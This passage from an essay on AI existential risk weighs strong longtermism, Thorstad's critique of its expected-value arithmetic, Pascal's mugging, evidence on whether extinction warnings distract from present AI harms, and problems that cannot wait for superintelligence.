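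In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) turn this into a general view about priorities, strong longtermism, on which the far future matters most. They take the far future to start about a century from now. On value, they hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. On duty, they hold that far-future effects are the main consideration in what people ought to do.

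Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on the far future with buying bed nets to protect people from malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000. A $100 donation therefore saves about a fortieth of a life. If humanity stays on earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. Spending the $100 on preventing extinction would then do more good than the nets if it cut the risk by more than one part in four quadrillion. They calculate that even a 0.01 per cent chance of people spreading across the galaxy adds at least 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total.

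Even someone who accepts these numbers may deny that they create a duty. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that ordinary moral limits no longer matter much when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a parent could reduce the risk of extinction very slightly by abandoning a sick child. The calculation might favour leaving, but most people would think that the parent should stay. Heikkinen, another philosopher, points out that such calculations conflict with views on which many small claims can't add up to outweigh one large one. A child who will die without a bed net has a very strong claim to help, while each of the 10<sup>14</sup> future people has only a minute chance of benefiting from the alternative. If only the strongest individual claim counts, the child should be helped, however many future people there are.

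Thorstad's objection, which he makes in "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), is to the arithmetic. A species that survives this century must also survive the next one, and the one after that. If the risk of extinction is *q* in every century and each century has value *v*, the expected value of the future is

$$V=\frac{1-q}{q}\,v$$

When *q* is one in six, the future is worth only five centuries rather than ten thousand. Whatever *q* is, removing all the risk from this century would add exactly one century of value, because the risk would return in the next.

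That makes the stakes much smaller, but still large. If a century contains ten billion lives, cutting this century's risk of extinction by a hundredth would be worth a hundredth of that, or 100 million lives. At what it costs to save a life with bed nets, that would be worth about $400 billion. Concern about extinction can therefore be reasonable even if humanity never fills the galaxy.

Longtermists usually reply that the risk will fall if humanity survives the next century or so, which would make surviving it worth far more than one extra century. One of the most common reasons for expecting this fall is that superintelligence might prevent pandemics and wars if people could control it. So the largest estimates of what survival is worth may depend on a version of the promise. Someone who thinks superintelligence could solve none of humanity's problems would need another reason to expect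 the risk to fall, such as settlements on other planets or wiser governments.

### Pascal's mugging

The long-term value argument can also lead people to act on tiny probabilities of enormous rewards. In a short 2009 paper, Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for an enormous reward the next day. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has positive expected value. Pascal calculates this correctly, hands over the wallet and loses his money.

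Critics think concern about superintelligence works the same way, with 10<sup>32</sup> lives in place of the reward. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may depend on how people should treat very small probabilities. One possible rule is to ignore any chance below some limit, such as the one in ten thousand that the Comte de Buffon suggested in the eighteenth century. But a company could then divide a dangerous project into a hundred stages, each with a risk of one in twenty thousand, and ignore them all, although the total risk would be about one in two hundred.

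A better reply is that the risk of an AI catastrophe may not be tiny. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. People insure against much smaller risks. Surveys like this are weak evidence about the true risk, but if the figure were right, lowering it to 4.9 per cent would save about eight million people now alive, on average, so the case for reducing the risk wouldn't depend on counting future generations.

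The chance that a particular donation or law makes the difference may still be tiny. That is also true of a single vote, but most people don't regard voting as a case of Pascal's mugging, because many votes together produce a foreseeable result. It is less clear that research on controlling superintelligence works this way, since a thousand papers might all be about the wrong kind of machine.

Companies can also make a Pascal's mugging argument, which uses a tiny chance of an enormous outcome to justify a demand, when they weigh an end to all disease against the cost of a data centre. Anyone who dismisses a one-in-a-million risk of extinction as too speculative should also dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of paradise.

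### Whether the concern distracts from present harms

In September 2026, shortly after Coxon's resignation, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to speculate about whether they were sincere, but argued that either way, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms everybody already knew about. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

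The charge is several years old. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about risk, disputes that demand. A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts, but the committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

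Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people care less about AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much impact those would have.

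The warnings clearly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller increase could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

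In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which was larger, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from no effect. Together, the experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people much less worried about bias or lost jobs.

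The experiments don't show how the headlines affect legislators or charitable foundations. Participants could give every problem a high rating, but legislators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The participants also read the headlines only once, so the experiments can't show the effect of hearing about extinction for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as humanlike, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether such stories change where institutions direct their money, expertise and regulation.

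There is some evidence that long-term concerns draw attention away from present problems. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, noted that the voluntary commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies covered only future models more powerful than any then available, so they did little about the reliability of products already on sale. When Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licences for future systems and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, observed that people at policy conferences would discuss how to stop AGI from controlling society but considered it too political to ask whether AI companies might control it.

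Funders have to choose between present and long-term needs. Thorstad writes that belief in a coming explosion of intelligence helped to shift charitable giving away from global health and towards preventing existential catastrophe. If bed nets save one life for every $4,000 spent, each $100 million that donors move from bed nets to AI safety means about 25,000 fewer lives saved in the near future. AI safety research may save more, but nobody can count how many.

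Lennard's case is weaker on public attention. By her own account, opposition to data centres was growing while the warnings were at their loudest, so the warnings can't have distracted people much. Coxon's resignation and the July break-ins, which came just before the warnings, also offer another explanation for their timing. Before then, talk of extinction had little effect on the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that such talk had failed to produce lasting political action, while people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's post reached its huge audience ten months later.

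Whether concern about the future displaces concern about the present depends largely on how people write the rules. If a law makes companies report serious incidents with all their AI systems, it can help both someone wrongly refused a loan by her bank's AI and someone worried about extinction. A law that applies only to models nobody has built yet helps neither of them for now. A company that supports a law limited to future models while lobbying against one that covers all its systems deserves Lennard's suspicion.

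### Problems that cannot wait for a superintelligence

Some people who take superintelligence very seriously neglect other problems because they expect it to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a common view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. On that view, everything depends on whether people can make a superintelligence pursue the goals they intend, because humanity loses control for good if they fail and can hand over every other problem if they succeed.

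MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a superintelligence could solve some of humanity's most pressing problems, but not all of them, because some will arrive before it does. An AI well short of superintelligence might help somebody make a biological weapon before any superintelligence exists to give advice. Climate change is already happening, and it gets worse while people wait for superintelligence.

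Even with excellent advice, people would have to decide very quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster while people think no faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

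Institutions are slower still. In 2020 an American advisory committee met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A superintelligence could point out that the rule was causing deaths, but officials would have to change it, and they could do that now without a superintelligence.

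Agreement on sharing the benefits of superintelligence may be the hardest thing to leave until later. At the moment no company or government can be sure of building it first, so each has some reason to agree that whoever does will share the benefits, in case another builds it first. Once one of them has it, the others will have little to offer in return for a share.
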